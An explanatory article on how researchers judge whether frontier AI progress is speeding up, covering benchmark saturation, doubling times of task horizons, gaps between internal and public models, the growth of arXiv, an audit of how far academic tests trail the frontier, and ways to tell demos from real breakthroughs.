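# Is frontier AI progress slowing or accelerating? How researchers judge the pace from preprints, demos and trend data

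## What would it mean for AI progress to slow down or speed up?

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which the most capable AI systems gain abilities. Researchers, forecasters and officials disagree about whether that rate is falling, steady or rising. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

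The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, such as recent members of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. A lab is a company or institute that trains such models. People usually learn about new abilities from preprints, system cards or demos. Preprints are papers made public before peer review or without it. A system card is a document that a developer publishes at release to report a model's test results and risks. A demo shows what a system can do on cases that the presenter chose. Most of the numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

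"Breakthrough" should have a stricter meaning than it does in headlines: a capability that earlier models lacked under the same conditions and that others confirm in their own tests. A new model that solves a problem using a hundred attempts and a search engine may have no new ability if the old model had only one attempt and no tools. Independent tests matter because models sometimes do worse in them than their developers reported, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, notes.

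### Level, rate and change of rate

A single breakthrough, even a real one, is little evidence of pace. If $C(t)$ is the level of capability of the best model at time $t$, the rate of progress is $C'$, how much that level rises per month or year, and acceleration is $C''$, the change in that rate. "AI has hit a wall" means that $C'$ is close to zero. "AI is slowing" means only that $C''$ is negative, which can be true while models improve quickly.

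A one-time jump in capability can look like a faster rate of progress. The standard example is Claude Mythos, a very large model that Anthropic previewed in 2026. Anthropic scores its models on an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks into a single score per model. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin said that Mythos brought about six months of progress in three on that scale. Over the next two months, the rate seemed to return to its earlier level. He attributed the jump to Anthropic training a much bigger model earlier than the past trend would have predicted, which gave a one-time benefit. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly worried that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unsustainable increase in training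 compute.

Suppose an index rises one point a month, jumps by three extra points, and then goes back to rising one point a month. It stays three points above its old line permanently, but its slope hasn't changed. Anyone who averages over the six months around the jump will get 1.5 points a month and report a 50% acceleration. Only more data after the jump can show whether the pace has changed, and Wiblin admitted that he had two data points, two months apart.

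A one-off jump and a faster trend can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with models that do not. It found that reasoning models brought a one-off gain, followed by a trend roughly two to three times as steep.

Whether progress has sped up also depends on the period it is compared with. On Wiblin's reading of the ECI, progress was roughly constant from 2022 to 2024 and has been two to three times faster since September 2024. By this measure, progress in mid-2026 was faster than in 2023 but about as fast as in 2025. People making these different comparisons often mistakenly think they disagree.

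### How steady progress produces a bending score

Benchmark scores cannot rise above 100%, and this alone makes them bend. Epoch AI, in building one of its indices, modelled the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the question's difficulty, and $a$ how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. This is a logistic curve. Now let ability rise by exactly one unit a year, set $a=1$, and treat a whole benchmark as if all its questions were equally hard. The table follows ability from three units below the benchmark's difficulty to three above, and adds another benchmark three units harder.

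| Year | Ability minus difficulty (easier test) | Score, easier test | Gain in points | Score, harder test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | | below 1% | |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 | below 1% | below 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 2% | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 5% | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 12% | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 27% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 50% | 23 |

An observer with only the easier test would report that progress sped up in the first three years and slowed in the last two, though it did neither. The same models take both tests, and in year 6 their scores on the easier one rise half as much as the year before, while their scores on the harder one rise more than in any previous year. "Progress is slowing" is therefore true only of the easier test's scores.

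By year 6 the easier test is close to saturation, meaning that top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. Flawed questions can make scores flatten sooner, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. A review that Stanford HAI cites found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%.

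Converting each score into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, removes the bend and turns the easier test's column back into −3, −2, −1 and so on. Indices that combine many benchmarks do something similar. But the correction is accurate only if the assumed curve is. With $a=2$ instead of 1, the same climb from 5% to 95% would take three years rather than six.

Even after the correction, the measures don't all agree. Epoch AI examined four in April 2026 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggested that labs had not focused their recent training on that kind of setting. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is little for detecting a change in slope. If training focus explains the difference, the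 skills really did improve at different rates, and no single pace describes them all.

### Absolute and proportional growth

Other measures have no ceiling, but the same results can show progress speeding up in absolute terms and slowing down in proportional terms. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed one such measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If the time horizon rose from 1 hour to 2, then 3.5, then 5.5 in successive years, the yearly additions would be 1, 1.5 and 2 hours, so absolute growth would be speeding up. The yearly growth factors would be 2, 1.75 and about 1.6, so proportional growth would be slowing down.

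Most researchers describe growth in time horizons proportionally, using a doubling time. A constant doubling time produces a curve that shoots upward on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic one. Wiblin put the doubling time at seven months until mid-2024 and four months since. Those figures imply growth of a little over threefold a year before the change and eightfold a year after it. On a logarithmic chart, "acceleration" means this kind of increase in the growth factor. Epoch AI also analyzes the logarithm of time horizons, so it counts exponential growth in hours as steady progress, though a newspaper could describe the same curve as explosive.

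The same choice arises with test scores. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) lists how much leading models had gained on three hard benchmarks over roughly the preceding ten months. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | October 2025 | Gain in points | Score multiplied by | Errors cut by |
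|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from over 100 fields) | 5% | 25% | 20 | 5 | 21% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 10% | 25% | 15 | 2.5 | 17% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75% | 85% | 10 | 1.1 | 40% |

Progress was fastest on Humanity's Last Exam and slowest on GPQA Diamond when measured by points or by ratio. When measured by the errors that remain, it was fastest on GPQA Diamond. That measure may well be the one that matters to someone who has to check every answer.

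Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, presses this point about as far as it goes. Talk of exponential improvement, walls or big leaps requires an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better", as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter". AI capability has no such scale, he argues. The mathematics is on his side. Take any measure $m(t)$ that rises over time and relabel its axis with any increasing function $g$. The new measure ranks every model exactly as before, but its acceleration is

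$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,g(m) = g'(m)\,m'' + g''(m)\,(m')^2$$

and the last term can be positive or negative depending on $g$. A suitable choice makes any smoothly rising curve straight.

The claim that "AI is accelerating" seems untenable unless it specifies a measure, but claims about particular measures can still be tested. For example, whether the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to four doesn't depend on whether hours are a good unit of ability. The evidence for acceleration is also stronger when measures built in different ways speed up at the same time, because there is no particular reason for quirks of scale to affect them all at once. The three accelerating measures in Epoch AI's study did speed up at around the same time, when reasoning models arrived, but they rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are less independent than one would like.

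### The public frontier and the internal one

So far "the best model" has meant the best publicly known model, but labs have better ones. The public frontier consists of released models, and the internal frontier consists of models that labs use before releasing them or never release. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models that METR learned of at Anthropic during an 11-week investigation in 2026. Their training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October, and all three were still unreleased when METR published its findings on November 5.

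A constant delay between the internal and public frontiers makes outsiders learn of an acceleration late, but a changing delay also distorts the rate of progress they see. If labs always release a model three months after they first have it, the public curve is the internal curve shifted three months later, with the same slope. If the delay instead grows from three months to six over one year, the public sees only nine months' worth of progress in those twelve months, an apparent slowdown of 25% even if the pace of research hasn't changed. If the delay then shrinks back to three months over the following year, the public sees fifteen months' worth in twelve. In general, if the delay is $L(t)$, the public rate at time $t$ is the internal rate at time $t - L(t)$ multiplied by $1 - L'(t)$.

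Public and internal progress may have diverged in the summer of 2026. On August 19, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused". He compared it to a motor race under a caution flag and cited a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. Meanwhile, Anthropic was finishing one internal model after another. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had gained on its in-house index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including the internal models changes the shape of the trend as well as its height. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but argues that this explanation fails when the internal models are included.

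Outsiders have few ways to check such claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the evaluators also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Labs do volunteer some internal results. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Such announcements give outsiders a glimpse of what unreleased models can do, but the lab chooses the problem and the timing.

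Released models can also mislead. Epoch AI warns that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress, and as a check it interpolates between record-setting models. Public mood is an even worse guide. By Wiblin's account, GPT-5 was right on the existing trend, but the public considered it a flop.

### The three positions

People who think AI progress is slowing argue first that labs are gaining less from what they put in. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) relayed reports in November 2024 that training on ever larger datasets was becoming less effective, and that OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, codenamed Orion, did not reliably outperform it. They also point to the gap between passing tests and doing jobs. A passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) shared that December calls this the capability-reliability gap and illustrates it with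 a food delivery app that works 80% of the time.

Those who see steady progress rely on long trend lines and distrust single releases. Bengio and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that capabilities were advancing "quickly and steadily", and Wiblin similarly reads Mythos as a single step. Some also dispute the idea that AI's help in building AI will lead to runaway progress, as Naam (2026) does in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

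The third camp holds that progress is accelerating, and cites steepening trend lines and data from inside the labs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's report to mean that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed within a year, and that AI's own contribution to research is now the main reason. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. For the claim about AI's contribution, she therefore relies, like everyone else outside the investigation, on her colleagues' judgment of evidence they could not publish.

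## Where do new results appear first, and how do practitioners keep up with them?

Most AI research, unlike the evidence that Anthropic redacted, is public. It usually appears first on arXiv, a preprint server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. By March 12, 2026, arXiv had received 2,980,812 papers across all its fields, according to its *Monthly Submissions* (2026) page.

### How a paper gets onto arXiv

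The author creates an account, uploads the paper and chooses a subject category, such as cs.LG for machine learning. Newcomers also need an established arXiv author in the field to endorse them, though arXiv endorses some automatically. Under its *Math Endorsement* rules, for example, this can happen if they have an institutional email address and have already claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. An endorser confirms that the author belongs in the field but doesn't check the results.

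Volunteer moderators then check whether the paper is scholarly and in the right category. They don't rerun experiments or check proofs, so a paper on arXiv hasn't been peer reviewed unless a journal or conference has reviewed it separately. Because this check is lighter than peer review, papers usually appear within days rather than months. Speed matters in AI because a peer-reviewed study can be partly out of date by the time it comes out (Axios, *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, 2026).

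Authors can replace a paper on arXiv with a new version. The site numbers the versions (v1, v2 and so on) and keeps the old ones public, so readers can see what changed. Many readers don't check, and an error that the authors corrected in v2 can remain for a long time in articles about v1.

### More papers than anyone can read

In 2025, arXiv received 136,823 new articles in computer science alone, nearly three times as many as in 2019. The monthly count rose from 8,432 in January to a peak of 13,732 in October, according to *Article statistics for 2025*. In machine learning, arXiv's *Authors and titles for February 2026* (2026) lists at least 3,743 papers for that month. Across all fields, arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, its first month above that level, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

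AI now writes some of these papers. Singh (2025), who interviewed Ginsparg for an essay on the problem, argues that fluent prose and tidy formatting used to be weak evidence of an author's effort but no longer are, because a language model can produce both in minutes.

arXiv has responded by tightening its rules. Since October 31, 2025, its computer science section has required proof of peer-reviewed acceptance for review articles, which summarize other papers, and position papers, which argue for a view. The Decoder links this change to a "flood" of such papers, many of them AI-generated. Neither kind needs an experiment, which probably makes them especially easy to generate.

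arXiv next changed its rule for first-time authors, who until January 21, 2026, needed only an email address from a reputable research institution. They now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as an attempt to stop a growing number of fraudulent submissions. In February, arXiv also began to require that papers be in English or include a full English translation, partly because its moderators are limited in what they can judge, according to Physics Today (2026).

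The harshest rule is a one-year ban for authors who evidently didn't check what an AI wrote. Signs include a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, or a note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers. After the ban, an author can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. But The Next Web notes that the rule catches only careless offenders. Someone who uses a language model to fabricate plausible data and deletes the leftover notes will probably go undetected.

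The number of papers is close to useless for judging the pace of AI, because it rises when AI makes papers easier to write and can fall when arXiv changes its rules. Computer science submissions dropped 17% between October and November 2025, just after arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers took effect. Conference deadlines also affect the monthly count, so the rule may explain only part of the drop, but it's very unlikely that research slowed by 17% in a month.

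### What labs publish elsewhere, and what they keep

A lab usually announces a frontier model in a blog post, often with a launch video, and publishes a system card at about the same time. Frontier models rarely appear first on arXiv. The lab's researchers post examples on social media, and within hours other people post failures. The videos and social media posts are demos, so they're the fastest of these channels but also the least reliable. The next section covers how to test them.

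A released model is much better evidence than a description of one, but how the lab releases it affects whether outsiders can repeat their tests later. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) mentions two releases on April 24, 2026. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available through its API, a paid connection to a model that the company controls. DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can test both models, but they can't repeat a test of GPT-5.5 if OpenAI changes or retires it. They can repeat a test of V4 Pro for as long as they keep the downloaded files.

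Labs used to explain more about how they built their models. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a preprint detailed enough for others to rebuild it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the training method, the amount of computation used in training and how the company assembled the training data. Disclosure seems to have declined further since then. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over the two most recent release cycles, according to figures from Stanford HAI's 2026 report cited by Gringras and Salahshoor.

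This limits what a preprint can show. Academics can measure what a released model does, but they usually can't tell whether it improved because of more computation, better data or a new method. Without access to the training data, they can't easily rule out contamination, which means that the data included test questions or answers. They also can't test a model a lab hasn't released unless the lab invites them in, as Anthropic did with METR. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that "the only checks on AI system development are internal to the firms themselves".

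The papers that labs publish are also a skewed sample, because a company has most reason to withhold the techniques that give it an advantage. If few new results appear on arXiv in a given year, research may have slowed, or labs may just have stopped publishing what worked.

### How practitioners narrow it down

lonepatient.top (2026), an anonymous site that sorts new arXiv papers automatically, counted 653 of them on September 10, 2026, including 165 in machine learning. Someone who spent five minutes on each of the 165 would need almost 14 hours. An automatic digest like this misses little, but it leaves the reader to work out which papers matter.

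With curated lists, other people choose the papers. On Hugging Face's Daily Papers page, for example, readers vote for papers they like. This is a good way to find out what other researchers are talking about today, but it favors famous labs, catchy titles and papers that come with code, so a careful study that fails to reproduce a popular result can easily go unnoticed.

Newsletters and blogs, such as Mowshowitz's and Willison's, add judgment and history. A good writer remembers if a lab made the same claim a year ago and what came of it. But readers can mistake five newsletters about one announcement for five separate confirmations, when all of them rely on the same blog post.

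Reading groups, in which a few people go through a single paper closely, are probably the best of these at noticing unfair comparisons and conclusions that don't follow. But a group that reads one paper a week needs some other filter to decide which paper to read.

Independent trackers follow models rather than papers. Epoch AI's ECI covered about 165 models in April 2026, which makes it useful for following the general trend. Epoch AI warns that a specialized model can score low despite being very capable in its field, and that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks. METR tests fewer models in more depth, mostly on software tasks, so it can detect when models become able to finish longer jobs, but its results are less informative about law or medicine. ARC Prize uses abstract puzzles that people find easy and keeps some of them unpublished to guard against contamination, but its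 tests are narrow. Artificial Analysis runs a set of benchmarks on many models soon after release and also compares their prices and speeds. This helps people choose a model but gives them little evidence of how it would handle a month-long project.

Someone who only wants to know whether the best public models have improved could follow these four and ignore most papers. That would also avoid a bias in the academic literature, the subject of the *Frontier Lag* audit.

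### How far academic tests trail the frontier

Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models tested in academic papers with the best ones available at the time. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 using terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Of 112,303 records, they kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on an applied task, such as medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and reported a numerical result. For each paper, they took the strongest model tested and subtracted its ECI score from that of the best public model on the date of the tests. They had enough information to do this for 12,668 papers.

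The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so under the study's main assumptions, the typical paper tested a model about ten months behind the frontier.

Readers are further behind than that, because they see the paper only after publication. The median gap to the frontier is 14.84 points, or about fourteen months, if the publication date is used for papers that give no test date. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common model in these papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

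Cost may be part of the reason. The authors note that a frontier reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times more per token (the unit of text that companies charge for) than a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same vendor. They don't estimate how much of the gap this explains.

Many papers also leave out how the researchers ran the model. Among papers with obtainable full text that tested a reasoning-capable model, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Yet about 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may be reading about a test of a small, cheap model with no tools and its reasoning switched off.

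The gap also widened by 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). If the frontier rose by 12.5 points a year and the gap grew by about 4, the models in papers improved by only about 8.4. Someone who followed AI only through these studies would see weaker systems and progress at roughly two-thirds of its actual speed. A growing delay between internal and public models would make progress look slower in the same way.

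After adjusting for field and year, the audit found that models tested in papers with negative conclusions were about as close to the frontier as those in papers with positive ones. It therefore doesn't support the suspicion that skeptics pick weak models to get the result they want.

### Checking one preprint before relying on it

*Frontier Lag* is itself a preprint, so it deserves the same checks as any other.

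A sensible first step is to write down the claim in one sentence and check whether the title goes further. The audit's subtitle refers to "capability misrepresentation", which here means that papers make broader claims than their tests support. Its authors don't accuse anyone of bad faith or claim that any particular result is wrong or would change with a better model, so it would be a mistake to cite the audit as proof that "most AI studies are wrong".

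A reader next checks the models and their dates, which in most papers means the model under test. In this paper, DeepSeek V4 Flash matters too, because it decided which papers to include and extracted what they had tested. The authors had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini but switched because of cost and coverage. As a check, the two authors labeled a sample themselves, and a language model directed by one of them settled their disagreements. Independent labelers would have been more convincing, since the results depend on whose labels are used. The share of abstracts that generalize about AI is 50.2% using one author's labels as the standard and 58.6% using the other's.

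The baseline is the weakest part. To find the best model available on the date of the tests, one needs that date, and only 18.4% of the full texts gave it. For the rest, the authors generally assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. Their headline depends heavily on this choice:

| Date of the tests | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Day of publication, if the paper gives no date | 14.84 |
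| 180 days before publication, if the paper gives no date | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication, if the paper gives no date | 3.83 |
| Only papers that give a date (746 papers) | 3.52 |

Among papers that gave their test dates, the gap was 3.52, only a third of the headline figure. But 3.52 may not hold for the whole literature. Medical papers gave a date far more often than coding papers (28% against 5%), and researchers who record their test dates may also choose their models more carefully.

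The measured gap between models also depends on the capability scale. Some papers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points on the ECI but zero on Artificial Analysis's index.

The sample is large enough that random error hardly matters. The 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 10.31 to 10.45, which looks impressively precise but takes no account of the guessed dates. In ordinary benchmark papers, small samples are a much bigger problem. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and score 80% and 84%. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

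$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} \approx 0.054$$

or 5.4 percentage points, more than the difference itself. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that only 16% of the studies in a review of AI benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models, so readers often have to do this calculation themselves.

The audit does fairly well on code and data. Its analysis plan was filed publicly in advance, and a web tool lets anyone look up an individual paper. But the full dataset is available only on request, which makes the headline numbers harder to check.

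Keeping up also means checking for revised versions. The audit first appeared on May 5, 2026, and the authors have since revised it. The abstract dated April 2026 gives a median gap of 10.85 points, widening by 5.53 points a year. The revised results give 10.45 and 4.07. The median gap barely changed, but its growth rate fell by about a quarter, and the old and new confidence intervals for that rate don't overlap. Anyone still quoting the earlier rate is overstating how fast academic tests are falling behind.

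Another study also found a widening lag. On September 10, 2026, Bin Tareaf and colleagues posted an analysis of 11,628 records on language models in medicine, measuring the time from the release of the newest model each record named to the record's publication. Gringras and Salahshoor say that neither study replicates the other, because they used different measures and different collections of papers. Still, the agreement makes it more likely that the lag is real and growing. The 10.45 points remain a rough estimate until someone redoes the calculation with better dates.

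## How can you tell a breakthrough from a good demo?

A demo proves that a system did something at least once. Viewers usually also conclude that the system would do the same on a case they chose, at the first attempt, without help and at a reasonable price, but this can be false even if everything in the demo is true.

### Chosen examples

Presenters choose successes for their demos, so ten impressive results could come from twelve attempts or a thousand. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, which it released that September, had solved ten open problems in mathematics. The solutions came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But checking the proofs doesn't show how many other problems the company tried. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) criticizes AI companies for disclosing little about the experiments behind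 their best mathematical results.

"AI solved an Erdős problem" is a similarly vague claim. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. Some became central to entire fields, but many attracted little attention and took only modest effort to solve once someone tried.

It's fairer to have someone else choose the cases before the test. Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who catalogs Erdős's problems, to pick the most significant and difficult ones still open in August 2026. He chose 68 of 652. Five models then got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a Lean proof or disproof. Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős*, their paper on the benchmark, that scattered demonstrations fall short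 of a systematic study. It's also true that Astra has solved ten open problems, but only its 3% success rate on this fixed list of hard ones gives any idea of its chances on the next hard problem.

Developers can also report their own failures. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an attempt to design proteins that attach to 15 targets. Two Claude models had overall hit rates above 20%, but rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. A demo of only the best target would suggest that nearly every design works, and a skeptic could make the method look worthless by showing only the worst. Anthropic also had two outside labs test the designs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

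### Repeated attempts and their cost

A system that succeeds only 10% of the time will probably succeed at least once if someone runs it 20 times. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is $0.9^{20}$, about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

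$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A recording of one success looks the same whether the system usually succeeds or almost never does. Repeated attempts make it easier to record a success, but they also make a failure more likely, which matters to someone who needs the system to work every time. A system that is right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of getting 20 tasks in a row right.

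Published scores sometimes include extra attempts too. In OpenAI's launch figures for Astra, as Willison relayed them, the model scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). If attempts at the same task are independent, its average score with one attempt could range from about 70%, if all the tasks were equally hard, to 99.2%, if Astra always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

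Real problems do vary in this way. After the official run, Epoch AI gave Astra more attempts at the Erdős problems, with larger budgets and various setups. It solved five of the 68 at least once:

| Problem | Attempts | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |

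Astra solved two problems in the official run, 74 and 126. It solved both every time, so its official score wasn't luck. Extra attempts let it solve problems 548 and 571, where a single attempt would probably have failed. On the other 63 problems, 172 attempts have so far produced no solutions, so the average success rate there is unlikely to be above 2% per attempt.

Saying that Astra settled a significant open problem for $47 would be true but misleading, because it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five. The useful figure is total spending, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

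Repeated attempts can be legitimate. A Lean checker rejects failed proofs automatically, so anyone with enough money can run a model a hundred times and keep what passes. In fields without such a checker, an expert has to read all hundred answers to find the good one, and a demo doesn't show that work. So it matters how the presenter found the successful answer, as well as how many attempts it took.

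### Edited video and hidden human help

In Google's December 2023 video introducing its Gemini models, Gemini seemed to chat aloud about what a person was drawing and doing in front of a camera, but Google had given it still images and typed prompts, and had shortened the delays. Editing is harmless if the presenter discloses it, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it labeled a video of a model playing puzzle games as sped up. An uncut recording with a visible clock would expose this kind of editing. A full transcript is even better because it also shows what people typed. Epoch AI has published transcripts for some of Astra's Erdős solutions, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran.

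Human help can be harder to spot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people remotely controlled some of the robots' actions. With a language model, people can help by choosing a promising question, giving a decisive hint or throwing out bad answers.

How much humans had helped became a public dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents, copies of Claude that plan and carry out tasks, searched a huge database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and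 narrowed them down to 20. Beside one of these genes, an agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the company said its researchers only wrote the initial instructions and did the lab experiments.

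Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described the same system. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He offered two explanations in CNN reporting carried by Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*: information about his work might have reached the model through its training, or people might have contributed more knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He thought the second more plausible and said he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work.

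In an experiment relevant to the first explanation, described in its preprint, Anthropic gave seven of its models the DNA sequences and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). So a model doesn't seem to need leaked information to see the repeats when it is given the right DNA. But the experiment didn't test the harder step of finding the right 20 genes among 200,000.

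The second explanation is harder to test. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Such experts can steer a search just by knowing which enzyme to ask about. To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic could publish every prompt and session log, and biologists elsewhere could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts.

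If Mestre is right that two groups made the same finding, it is more likely to be real. The dispute is over whether it was new and how much Claude contributed. Its importance is also uncertain, because nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but said that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

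### A tailored harness

A harness is the software around a model during a test: its tools, memory, retries and instructions. Changing the harness can affect a score as much as changing the model. This happened on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people.

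GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long histories (compaction), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

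In September, ARC Prize tested Astra both ways and published the results on the same day. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness adds the features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs (to the nearest thousand dollars):

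| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

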